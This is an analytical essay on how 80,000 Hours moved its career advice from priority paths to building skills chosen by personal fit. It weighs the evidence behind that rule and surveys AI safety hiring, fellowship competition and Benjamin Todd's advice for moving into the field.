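# 80,000 Hours' skills-based approach to career planning and its use in AI safety

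## From career paths to skills: how the advice changed

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches careers and advises people on how to use theirs to do good. Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours has written mainly for college graduates in rich, mostly English-speaking countries who want a positive impact to be the main aim of their work and who like to approach the question analytically. It has warned these readers that its positions often change every couple of years and that it is rarely more than about 70% confident in its answers.

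Since 2023, 80,000 Hours has built its introductory advice around skills. It advises readers to find a useful skill set (a broad cluster of abilities, such as research or organisation-building) that suits them, get good at it, and then apply it to a pressing problem.

The advice depends on the idea of career capital, meaning whatever puts a person in a better position to have an impact later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* divides it into five components: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway, meaning savings. Two years on a legislator's staff, for example, might give someone a working knowledge of how bills pass, useful contacts and a good credential, but almost no savings. 80,000 Hours added character in 2023, in a guide that also gave more space to avoiding harm, following the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder,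 Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's best-known donors.

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do at something, meaning whether they can learn it quickly, stick with it and have a chance of excelling. 80,000 Hours has long considered it important, but its advice on when readers should think about it has changed.

A student who writes well and worries about pandemics could plan her career in three ways. If she starts from the problem, she finds out what pandemic prevention lacks and trains for that. If she starts from a path, she picks a destination, such as advising on biosecurity policy, and works backwards through the degrees and jobs that lead there. If she starts from a skill, she asks what she could become very good at, chooses communication, practises it wherever she can find a demanding audience, and applies it to pandemics when an opportunity appears.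 All three approaches may lead her to the same job, but they differ in what she commits to first and in what she still has if she doesn't get that job.

### Transferable capital, then priority paths

From 2016 to 2019, 80,000 Hours' core advice was in a career guide, which its founder, Benjamin Todd, also self-published as a book. The 2017 version prioritised transferable career capital, meaning skills, credentials and connections that are useful in very many jobs. It recommended consulting as one way to build this capital, and treated failing to build it as a mistake. The reasoning was that people tend to do their most influential work in their forties, and nobody in their twenties can know which problems will matter most by then.

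80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) explains that pursuing flexibility can keep people from getting the experience that leads to the most impactful jobs, such as working in an AI lab or studying synthetic biology. The organisation had changed its mind well before it rewrote the guide. Its annual report for 2017 already favoured narrower career capital, aimed at the problems that looked most important at the time, but the old chapter stayed up on the site. A critic on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, pointed out the contradiction. 80,000 Hours apologised and added a note to the chapter.

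The 80,000 Hours article *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* set out the method that took over. Readers were to start by choosing two to four global problems, then identify the bottlenecks holding back progress on each and find career paths that would relieve them. Only after that were they to narrow the list by personal fit, and then estimate the impact of their top options numerically. Anyone left with no suitable option was to start again.

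The article offered five broad categories of career: research in relevant areas, government and policy, work at effective non-profits, applying an unusual strength to a needed niche, and otherwise earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It then singled out ten "priority paths":

- AI policy and strategy
- technical research on AI safety
- grantmaking focused on the top problems
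- work in effective altruist organisations
- operations management in organisations concerned with global catastrophic risks and effective altruism
- global priorities research, which compares the problems themselves
- strategy and research on biological risks
- specialising in China
- quantitative trading in order to give
- research on the psychology of decision-making

The "key ideas" series, which replaced the career guide as the core content in 2019, kept much the same order. It began with ethics, followed by global problems, career paths and personal fit. Career capital came after these, under strategy.

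### What readers complained of

80,000 Hours described its priority paths as extremely competitive, and the forum critic objected that most people who followed the advice would therefore end up on their back-up plan. That made the back-up plan the part that most needed working out, yet the site had almost nothing concrete on it. 80,000 Hours replied that its planning tool did ask for a Plan B, a less competitive option near the first choice, and a Plan Z in case everything went wrong. Its examples of a Plan Z included moving back in with parents and returning to last summer's job at a deli. The critic answered that the deli might not be hiring and that many people lack the resources these plans assume.

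80,000 Hours also defended its narrow focus. It had a small staff, plenty of ordinary careers advice existed elsewhere, and it thought it could do more good by helping to fill a few crucial shortages than by serving every graduate. That seems a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone deciding whether to risk a priority path needs to know how much worse off they would be if it didn't work out.

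80,000 Hours began using the phrase "talent gaps" partly to correct the impression that effective altruism was all about earning to give. Some readers concluded that organisations in the movement were short of capable people in general and would hire them readily, and were then rejected repeatedly. 80,000 Hours had meant a shortage of people with particular skills, and it came to prefer the term "skill bottlenecks". A writer who was about to join its staff described a related misreading, in which people treated the site as a single list of careers ranked from best to worst and felt like failures when they missed the top entries. The writer urged readers to make their own lists of the options open to them. An undergraduate studying English replied that they had felt lost, believing no priority path was open to them, until they noticed operations management.

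These accounts come from people who cared enough to post, so they can't show how common the experience was. 80,000 Hours said that it also heard from readers whom the site had made more motivated and ambitious, and that the overall effect was hard to know. But its staff accepted that a concrete list of top options drew people in, even alongside advice to use their own judgement, and that they had no great answer to this.

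### Karnofsky's aptitudes

On 4 June 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and by then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested a different starting point. *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021) proposed that people who give great weight to the long-run future organise their career choices around aptitudes. An aptitude is an ability that someone can build in many different roles and causes, including at organisations with no connection to effective altruism, and then apply to many different jobs. He listed nine: building and running organisations, politics and bureaucracy, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security and academia.

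In the 80,000 Hours Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky said that a career path tends to have a particular endpoint, sometimes within one cause or even one organisation. He called the distinction between paths and aptitudes fuzzy, since academia, for example, is on his list of aptitudes but is plainly also a path.

Karnofsky's main practical argument was that building an aptitude gives people earlier and more frequent feedback than aiming at a scarce job. Whether a given cause has a vacancy in a given year is largely a matter of chance, so someone aiming at such a job can go a long time without learning whether they are any good at the work. For someone learning to run organisations, he suggested looking at raises, promotions and performance reviews, and at whether impressive colleagues would give a glowing reference. Someone trying to become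 a communicator could expect a fairly good idea of their fit within two or three years. For independent research, he guessed that someone with an excellent fit would reach the early milestones after about a year of full-time effort, or two to three years at one day a week. He did not think the framework would make the jobs any easier to get, but it might help people start learning sooner which work suited them.

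About six months after reading *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, one reader commented that it had probably made their plans worse, because it had let them carry on much as before with a slight tilt towards self-improvement. They thought it was better to ask first what needs to happen in the world, then which skills would help, and to learn those. They acknowledged that the safer, aptitude-based route was probably right for many people. The worry is that a person can become excellent at something and never get round to working on the problem, which is the reverse of the worry about priority paths.

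An 80,000 Hours staff member commented under the post with "very quick reactions" on the organisation's behalf. The staff member agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky had said about which talents to develop, but thought he might put more weight on personal fit. The staff member also conceded that the organisation's own five categories were too high-level and were often overshadowed by its priority paths. Karnofsky's list was more specific and included practical tests of fit, and 80,000 Hours could see itself adapting it. When he appeared on its podcast later that year, the organisation described his perspective as "very different" from its own, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier comment unless they differed mostly in emphasis. The 80,000 Hours Podcast also relayed Karnofsky's recommendation to consider a career from both perspectives and ideally several others.

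### The 2023 guide and the skills series

The reform took about a year. 80,000 Hours stopped updating the key ideas series in 2023. It moved most of the articles to an "advanced series" and left the rest as they were early that year. It published a new career guide in May but did not announce it until September.

The return to a guide had little to do with aptitudes. When 80,000 Hours switched to the more serious key ideas series in 2019, it expected people to spend less time on the site, but the drop was larger than it had predicted. Its user survey also suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely to have found and used the old guide. So it brought back the format and the informal tone, and rewrote the advice on career capital at the same time.

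80,000 Hours' new advice was to "get good at something useful". Readers should choose valuable skills that fit them, find opportunities to practise those skills, and have concrete back-up plans in mind instead of relying on general transferability, as the 2017 guide had. The staff still preferred more transferable skills, other things being equal. They had become less enthusiastic about consulting as a route to the most pressing problems, though they thought it remained the best choice for some. This position falls between the flexible capital of 2017 and the narrow capital that followed it. It also partly addresses the forum critic's concern, since a skill set that several kinds of employer want is itself part of a back-up plan, although the reader still has to work out the rest.

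80,000 Hours published its first profiles of individual skills in September and October 2023, beginning with research, policy and software, and updated several of them in December. *The most useful skills for making a difference*, an overview by Benjamin Hilton and Todd, also dates from that December and is listed first in the selection on 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* page. 80,000 Hours formally launched the series, with eight skill sets, in February 2024, and the announcement appeared on the EA Forum on the 14th.

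80,000 Hours explained the launch by saying that many readers had come away from its site underrating career capital and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact. It argued that the impact of jobs is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few do far more good than the typical one, and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach those few. Neglecting it can therefore mean giving up a lot of impact later for a small gain now. Building career capital and having immediate impact often conflict less than people suppose, because a good place to learn may also work on an important problem. The announcement gave no figures on how many readers had made this mistake. If they had, a likely reason is that the site's most prominent feature for several years had been a list of jobs to aim for.

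The staff said that discussions with Karnofsky and his post on aptitudes had partly inspired the focus on skills. Their other reason was that "build useful skills" works as a rule of thumb for career capital as a whole, because credentials and connections come much more easily to someone who already has something useful to offer.

*The career and the community* (2019), an essay written while the movement was still arguing about talent gaps, raised an older objection to that rule. It warned that calling a field "skills-constrained" could mislead people just as "talent-constrained" had. It described CSET, a think tank on security and emerging technology led by Jason Matheny, as exciting largely because Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials, knew how US politics worked and were generally very competent. It considered these things as important as their skills. 80,000 Hours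 does tell readers to seek credentials and connections deliberately, so the disagreement is over how far these follow from skill. The essay's account seems to me more realistic for politics, where much depends on who already trusts you.

80,000 Hours kept its career paths after introducing the skills-based approach. Its website menu continued to list ten "top-recommended careers", including AI safety research, grantmaking and operations, beside the eight skills, and it was still publishing career reviews in the spring of 2026. Readers who know which job they want can go straight to its profile, but the organisation now suggests that everyone else start with skills.

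In May 2026 Penguin published the guide as a book called *80,000 Hours*, with the subtitle *How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. The announcement, *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2026), describes it as a full revision of the online guide, with new chapters on AI risks and on the most valuable skills for a future with AI. The book doesn't assume its reader will work on any one cause, although the organisation had turned its own focus towards advanced AI in 2025. Its chapters on choosing a problem come before a section called "How to Get Good at Something Useful".

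Todd summarized the advice in an interview with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2026) as exploring promising paths by trying things out, building valuable skills, and then using those skills on meaningful problems while also getting what you personally want from a career. He described a career as a series of next steps and said people can build a good one without knowing where it is leading. He advised shortlisting options that would be both good for the world and fulfilling, then choosing mainly by which you would be best at.

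## The skills on the list and the case for choosing by personal fit

80,000 Hours named eight skill sets when it announced its series on the EA Forum, in *80,000 Hours new series on building skills*. Each is broad enough to cover many different jobs:

- Policy and political skills: getting things done inside very large institutions, especially national governments.
- Organisation-building: helping a good organisation work better through management, operations, legal and financial oversight, entrepreneurship or fundraising.
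- Research: finding answers to open questions that bear on global problems.
- Communicating ideas: conveying important ideas in a compelling way, so that other people focus on the right things.
- Software and tech skills: learning to code, then building useful software or running analyses.
- Experience with an emerging power: getting to know a country, above all China, well enough to help improve global coordination.
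- Engineering: developing and deploying technology other than software.
- Expertise relevant to a top problem: specialist and sometimes niche knowledge, such as vaccinology, AI hardware or development economics.

The list resembles Karnofsky's nine aptitudes, though 80,000 Hours put entrepreneurship under organisation-building and did not list information security, community building or academia separately. 80,000 Hours also added engineering, emerging powers and specialist expertise.

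Between November 2024 and August 2026, 80,000 Hours removed engineering from the list in *The most useful skills for making a difference*, leaving seven skills, and gave no reason on the page. Its *Engineering skills* had recommended biomedical, chemical and electrical engineering because of their relevance to pandemics and AI hardware. In May 2026, its *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* put engineering, "especially for pandemic prevention", in a secondary group of specialist areas that it considered valuable but "less targeted at the most crucial gaps". That would explain the removal, but 80,000 Hours doesn't connect the two.

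80,000 Hours also made a smaller edit to the advice itself. In November 2024, it recommended choosing between the skills "primarily" by which one you could be best at. By August 2026, it recommended choosing by what you could be best at "as well as what's most likely to be useful in future". But it still described the differences in usefulness between the skills as "probably relatively minor" in its answers to common questions further down the page, which hadn't changed. That isn't very consistent with the new advice, since there is little reason to weigh minor differences alongside personal fit.

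### The rule for choosing

In those answers, 80,000 Hours puts personal fit first, followed by the back-up options a skill provides if someone wants to change path or stop focusing on impact for a while, and the skill's usefulness for the problems they consider most pressing. Someone choosing from the list can mostly ignore usefulness, because 80,000 Hours has already selected the skills for it.

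80,000 Hours usually recommends starting with one skill and adding a second when an opportunity appears, which was also Karnofsky's advice. Combinations can be valuable. A reasonably strong programmer who is also a reasonably strong manager, for example, may contribute more by managing engineers than by doing either job alone. A skill that isn't on the list is fine if someone could excel at it. 80,000 Hours wouldn't normally steer people towards anthropology, but the response to Ebola depended partly on anthropologists, who knew how funeral customs could spread the disease and how to change those customs.

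One of Karnofsky's two rules of thumb for choosing an aptitude is to minimise the number of people who are more in demand for it than you are. This differs slightly from fit, which 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the people likely to take it. The hundredth most sought-after person in a huge field may be many times as productive as the average there, but Karnofsky's rule would favour a smaller field in which only ten people were ahead of them.

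His other rule was to take intuitions and feelings seriously, even though he didn't think people's instincts about careers were usually correct. He thought most good careers involve a lot of experimenting, and that people learn faster from experiments they are excited about.

He also proposed ways to tell whether the choice is working. In politics and bureaucracy, the test is how quickly and impressively someone is advancing by the institution's own standards. They should also ask whether they can keep it up, since how far people get depends heavily on how long they stay. For independent research, his guess of about a year's full-time effort referred to four milestones:

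- spending regular time on the work and producing something
- making several points that the researcher considers new, valid and important
- persuading at least several people whose judgement the researcher respects
- forming connections that could lead to funding or a job

He expected many people to find the first of these the hardest. For community building, he allowed one to three years to bring together a group that at least ten people regularly attend, including a few who are especially promising.

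A commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that conventional success was such a good guide. By the commenter's informal count, more than 60% of the longtermists they knew with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them. Karnofsky replied that he had meant success as an early sign of fit and wasn't recommending that people collect credentials. The distinction is reasonable but easy to forget in a field that rewards credentials.

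### Four claims behind the rule

The argument for choosing by fit has four premises:

1. The skills on the list differ little in how useful they are.
2. One person's fit differs a lot from skill to skill.
3. The best performers in a field account for a large share of what it achieves.
4. Connections and credentials come more easily to people who have something useful to offer.

If all four are true, a person loses little by ignoring the differences between the skills and gains a lot by picking the one they could be best at.

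80,000 Hours gives no data for the claim about usefulness, but argues that each skill is so broad that someone who has it can find many ways to be useful. Karnofsky went further and said that variance within aptitudes "probably mostly swamps" variance between them. He expected an outstanding person in any of his nine aptitudes to have enormous impact, and someone barely hanging on to a job to have less, even in a role that looks important on paper. He still believed that some aptitudes do more good than others at a given level of success, but said any figures he gave would be wild guesses.

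The evidence for connections and credentials is mostly anecdotal. 80,000 Hours cites Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from champion bodybuilder to film star to governor of California, and Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media skills to promote nuclear energy. These examples show that success in an unrelated field can lead to influence, but not how often it does, because nobody collects the stories of successful people who never gained that influence.

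### How much people differ

Todd and Max Daniel, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, informally reviewed the research on performance. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd reports that the top 10% of performers produce between a third and almost all of the output in areas such as book sales, scientific citations and start-up profits. In one sample of start-ups, about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity. The spread is much smaller in many regular jobs, where the top 10% produce about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. The top 10% in these jobs are therefore about two and a half times as productive as the average worker.

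One explanation for the larger gaps is that small advantages multiply in some kinds of work, while gaps stay small where abilities simply add up. In an invented example, a project has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of projects, while someone who does so 85% of the time will finish about 20%.

Luck and popularity can produce the same pattern. A lottery has very unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the forum version of the review, made a similar point about authors. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author, but the commenter guessed that they and their marketing teams are only a little better, in a market where the winner takes most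 of the sales. Todd accepts that luck probably plays a significant role, but guesses that future performance is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, though less so than past results suggest. The clearest evidence comes from science, where students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications.

Fit matters more for some skills than for others. 80,000 Hours says that in a field like research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several times, enough to justify changing paths. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* also cites a study of leaders across several fields in which the bottom half produced only about 15% of the output, less than a third of the average per person. A middling researcher may therefore fall much further below the average for their field than a middling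 administrator, so someone who expects to be middling at both has a reason to prefer administration.

The argument also has a gap, because all of these figures compare different people in the same field, while the rule depends on one person's fit varying between fields. General intelligence and conscientiousness both predict performance to some degree across jobs, so someone with plenty of both may do well at several of the listed skills. 80,000 Hours says only that fit "likely varies substantially" across them. That is plausible, since most people can think of a brilliant researcher who would make a terrible manager, but the data on star performers don't establish it.

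### How well anyone can predict fit

Even if fit varies a lot, a person can only choose by it if they can tell where theirs is highest. To assess how well fit can be predicted, 80,000 Hours relies on a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies, spanning a century, of the tests employers use to select staff. It gives the correlation between each test's results and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

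| Selection method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.31 |
| Match between interests and job | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance. The studies also cover only the first couple of years in a job, and predictions over a whole career are probably less accurate. An older 80,000 Hours article, *Personal fit*, put the best predictors at 0.5 to 0.65, so the organisation has less reason to be confident in such predictions than it once thought.

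80,000 Hours considers an unstructured interview the closest thing on the list to going with your gut, and concludes that people should test their options instead of trying to find their calling by introspection. It suggests starting with the smallest test, a few hours of reading, followed by conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree. Applying for jobs is also a test, since employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work. 80,000 Hours also recommends averaging the opinions of at least five experts instead of trusting one. Some of what looks like personal ability depends on the workplace. One study found that star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after a rival firm hired them.

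Karnofsky argues that personal fit, though hard to predict, is still easier to judge than most other criteria for choosing a career, such as how much good a job does. People can also keep improving their estimate of fit as they work. After two years someone usually knows whether they are a good manager, but they may never find out how much their organisation's work reduced the risk of a pandemic.

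### Fit against usefulness

80,000 Hours calculates total impact by multiplying the average impact of an option by personal fit. Suppose a graduate would be twice as productive as the average organisation-builder but only half as productive as the average researcher. Her fit is then four times as high in organisation-building, and she should choose it unless the average researcher does more than four times as much good as the average organisation-builder.

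That is a comfortable margin, but it depends on her having judged her fit correctly. If her estimates are about as reliable as a good selection test, with a correlation of 0.4, she should keep only 40% of each estimate's difference from the average. This lowers her estimate for organisation-building from 2 to 1.4 and raises her estimate for research from 0.5 to 0.8, so research now needs to be only 1.75 times as useful to be the better choice. The adjustment is crude, but any sensible version would shrink the margin. The less people know about their fit, the more the rule depends on the claim that the listed skills are about equally useful, for which 80,000 Hours offers no data.

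The rule would fail badly if someone applied it to every job in the economy. 80,000 Hours' *The world’s biggest problems* says that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact by over 100 times, which would make it the most important factor. No plausible difference in fit could make up for that. On the original estimates, if the graduate builds an organisation that works on a minor problem, her impact is 2. As a poor researcher on a problem 100 times as pressing, she would score 50, assuming she was hired and didn't take a better researcher's place. But she could also build an organisation that works on the pressing problem and score 200.

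The best case for choosing a skill by fit is that the skills on the list are useful for many problems, so someone can pick the one that suits them without giving up the much larger gains from working on the right problem. But they get those gains only if they eventually move to a pressing problem. The rule is harder to defend when 80,000 Hours extends it beyond the list and says that being good at something less useful is better than being mediocre at something very useful. That is true when the difference in usefulness is small, but not when it is a hundredfold and the person can't use their success to help with something more important.

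Todd discussed the same trade-off before the skills series existed. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he worried that 80,000 Hours was nudging people towards economics who would be only a bit above average there, when they could have been outstanding psychologists. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that someone only slightly better at psychology might still do more good in economics, and Todd agreed that it was a matter of degree. He also said that 80,000 Hours had begun with what the world needs because ordinary careers advice begins and ends with a person's strengths. He was concerned about devoted followers who had heard that message too often. Someone who has never considered which problems are most important probably needs to hear more about what the world needs.

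### Carrying on as before

The forum reader who thought Karnofsky's post had made their plans worse still understood why he would give such advice to a large audience, since a community full of people whose long shots had failed would be of little use in a crisis. But they thought exceptional people should take more risks. They also thought people should be suspicious of career advice that leaves them doing roughly what they had already planned, because it would be a surprising coincidence if that were also the best way to help.

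Karnofsky's signs of being on track don't show whether someone has merely carried on as before, since a promotion at an advertising agency counts as much as one at a pandemic charity. He accepted this for the early years, when he thought performing well mattered more than the mission, but advised giving the mission more weight once people know their strengths and are no longer improving quickly. He has also argued that changing cause later is easier than changing role, because a great salesperson can work for a different cause but would struggle to become great at something else. He warned, though, that a late move can mean a large cut in pay and status. People who intend to make one need savings, contacts and a willingness to give up a comfortable position.

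The best reply to the objection is to keep the skills but start with the world's problems. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes*, an exercise written for a Stanford conference on existential risk, does this in under an hour. Participants name the most important problems they can think of, imagine that someone has solved them, and list the skills that person needed. Only then do they consider what they are or could become excellent at, and how to test it with little effort over the next few weeks. Ten minutes is very little time for the questions about problems, but asking them first makes it harder to mistake an existing plan for the best one.

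80,000 Hours gives similar advice to people in mid-career, who often look only for jobs that use the skills they already have. Someone from banking may look for a banking job with a large social impact and overlook policy or organisation-building, where much of their experience would be useful. 80,000 Hours suggests that they ask experts on the most pressing problems what is missing, and be willing to spend a couple of years learning something new.

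## Using the skills in AI safety work

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the staff thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, which left little time to influence it before laws and norms settled. (They have since changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because they now think arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely than they did before.) 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to research several others.

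80,000 Hours now planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Its existing articles and podcasts stayed online, though it might promote them less, and its job board kept listing jobs outside AI but set a higher bar for them. It would judge new projects by how much they helped AI go better, even if they weren't about AI, so pandemics stayed in scope where AI increases the risk. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported that the organisation had grown to 50 staff.

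80,000 Hours also posted the announcement on the EA Forum, where one commenter was sad to lose an adviser that had spent thirteen years learning to serve people with different priorities. The commenter thought newer and smaller projects couldn't quickly match its reputation or search rankings, and would have preferred a separate AI organisation under another name. The commenter added that short timelines make some other work more urgent, because if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear security and biosecurity need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

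A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey how urgent they thought the problem was. They expected the career guide to remain useful to people who were sceptical about AI. They also conceded that the change might lose some of their traditional audience, which could even reduce their impact on AI. The staff member was candid about these costs, but other organisations would still have to do the research that 80,000 Hours has given up.

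80,000 Hours hardly had to change its advice on building skills, since a good manager is as useful to an animal charity as to an AI institute. But it now gives readers much less help with applying those skills to problems other than AI. A manager who wants to work on factory farming can still read the old articles, but would get better current advice from Animal Advocacy Careers or Probably Good, which 80,000 Hours mentioned in its announcement. Todd used to see flexibility as a reason to build effective altruism instead of working on AI directly, because a community interested in doing good could switch causes as the evidence changed. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that shorter AI timelines had strengthened the case for direct work.

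### What the work consists of

Todd also said in that interview that people tend to equate AI safety with the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and assume it needs only technical researchers. He still considers loss of control probably the most important and neglected risk. But he expects AI to transform society as the Industrial Revolution did, ten times faster, and thinks that problems such as the concentration of power need many people without technical training.

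Much of what is known about AI safety jobs comes from employers. Barnes and Todd surveyed people running leading organisations in the field, and Barnes (2025) reported the results in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship pairing new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring, though she had been in the field for only four months.

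The table below combines their findings with 80,000 Hours' descriptions of the skills. Employers have published less about communication and China, so the signs of fit for those two skills are based on 80,000 Hours' general definition of personal fit.

| Skill set | Work in AI safety | Ways in | Signs of good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and software | Finding technical ways to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems; building and running experiments | Research fellowships; for production roles at AI companies, years of software engineering | Picking promising questions and making progress without close supervision |
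| Policy and politics | Legal and policy research, advocacy, government work, safety policies inside AI companies | One to three years of general policy experience; government internships | Explaining technical issues simply, working with opponents, tolerating slow progress |
| Organisation-building | Operations, recruitment, running programmes, managing researchers | Management in a growing start-up or nonprofit; promotion from a junior post | Reasoning openly about strategy and making colleagues more productive |
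| Communication | Media relations, public writing, correcting misconceptions | Published work that employers can inspect | Improving quickly with feedback and wanting to keep publishing |
| China expertise | Understanding China's AI industry and improving international coordination | Mandarin and knowledge of the country, followed by study of AI safety | Steady progress in the language and lasting interest in the politics |
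| Specialist knowledge | Protecting AI models from theft; advising on AI chips, law or economics | A career in the specialism, followed by study of AI safety | Applying deep knowledge to a problem outsiders have missed |

According to MATS Research, the largest AI companies divide technical work between researchers, who test new ideas, and engineers, who build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill the engineering jobs from their existing staff. For research, the most elusive quality is "research taste", the ability to choose a promising direction and scope a project sensibly.

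Technically strong candidates for policy jobs often don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how regulators act. MATS Research concluded that much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. Zurek points out that many policy jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, and that some require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree.

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* gives the fullest account of organisation-building. A chief operating officer helps set an organisation's strategy and builds the systems to carry it out. A chief of staff takes on some of a leader's work, such as running a hiring round or drafting public statements. Recruiting leads find and assess candidates. Programme and research managers run fellowships, events or teams of researchers.

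These jobs usually require "context", the field's term for an understanding of AI risk and of how the organisation hopes to reduce it. For example, an operations director may have to decide how much to save for next year when her colleagues expect AI to change drastically within three years. Zurek says organisations can often hire outsiders for "hard" operations, such as finance and law, but usually want someone who already knows the field for "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or talent.

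Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, but she found very few programmes that train people for this work. Future demand is hard to predict because AI systems are getting better at cybersecurity.

### Too few people, too many applicants

In the May 2026 interview, Todd said that many of the organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours named operations as their biggest shortage. He called communications another huge bottleneck and said there was still a great need for people in policy and government. 80,000 Hours' career review reports that in two surveys, one its own and one by a grantmaker, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs.

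Barnes listed four groups that were hard to find: potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. He gave no percentages, so it's unclear how many respondents named each group. Thirty-eight leaders are a useful sample of a small field, but 80,000 Hours chose which organisations to ask. Jobs that are hard to fill also may not be the ones where another person would do the most good.

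Fellowships are highly competitive. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. There were about 16 applicants per offer among people who selected empirical research and 26 among those who selected policy and strategy, though applicants could choose more than one track. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

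Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 40% chance of at least one offer. In practice, the programmes look for similar qualities, so someone rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by others. Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant reports spending 22 hours on MATS alone, including a three-hour work test, and getting no offer.

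Jobs can be just as competitive. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It reports that one special projects position received 670 applications, and that one senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

In February 2026, a writer on the EA Forum complained in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that the organisation kept asking for more people while strong candidates couldn't find work. Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often lack the context or particular skills a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to absorb more people even when a problem needs them.

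MATS Research found the same difficulty in technical work. Senior researchers can supervise only a few newcomers, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, and junior researchers have few places to become senior. The field might solve this with more research managers, but not with more applicants. Zurek notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, which makes the job a plausible choice for people who are good at organisation-building.

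Employers may be turning away some of the people they need. Several experienced candidates in *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought organisations were too afraid of hiring the wrong person and ignored the harm of leaving a post empty for months. Employers had some reason for caution, since one found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Still, people in the field expect drastic change within a few years, so they should probably treat an eight-month delay as a serious loss.

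### Todd's route into the field

Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for the 80,000 Hours Podcast on 7 May 2026, summarized his advice as a way to move into AI risk within months. Todd said it wasn't easy but that he had seen many people do it:

1. Take a crash course in the main risks, the disagreements over timelines, the proposed solutions and the organisations involved. Todd suggests 80,000 Hours' essential readings and a course from BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety.
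2. Choose a broad way to contribute, such as operations, policy and communications, technical research or a specialism, and pick out possible employers.
3. Talk to as many people in the field as possible. Ask how someone with your skills could help, and what to do over the next three months to become the best possible candidate for a particular job.
4. Apply for many jobs and fellowships.
5. Use any spare time on a portfolio project, such as a piece of software or a series of articles.
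6. Reassess. Anyone with offers takes the best one and reviews their position after a year or two.

People without an offer can spend one or two years learning a useful skill wherever they can learn it well, whether at a start-up, in government or by working on a different cause. Todd's interview with 80,000 Hours also covers ways to help without changing jobs, such as donating, explaining the risks to others and building political support for a pause in AI development.

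*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes how the writer found a policy job three months after leaving software engineering in 2023, despite expecting the switch to take years. The writer warned that the story might not generalise and that the move had involved trade-offs. Because some hiring processes are slow, three months seems more realistic for becoming a credible applicant than for starting work.

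Suppose a woman manages operations for a 60-person medical charity and has never worked on AI. She spends the first month on a course and the readings, then chooses organisation-building. People she meets tell her that a 40-person research institute plans to double in size. For her project, she writes a plan for that expansion, covering whom to hire first and how the budget should change if AI advances faster than expected. The plan gives employers evidence of her judgement, which managers otherwise find hard to show because they rarely have published work. She applies for senior posts at small institutes, and for finance and human resources jobs at larger ones, where she needs less context.

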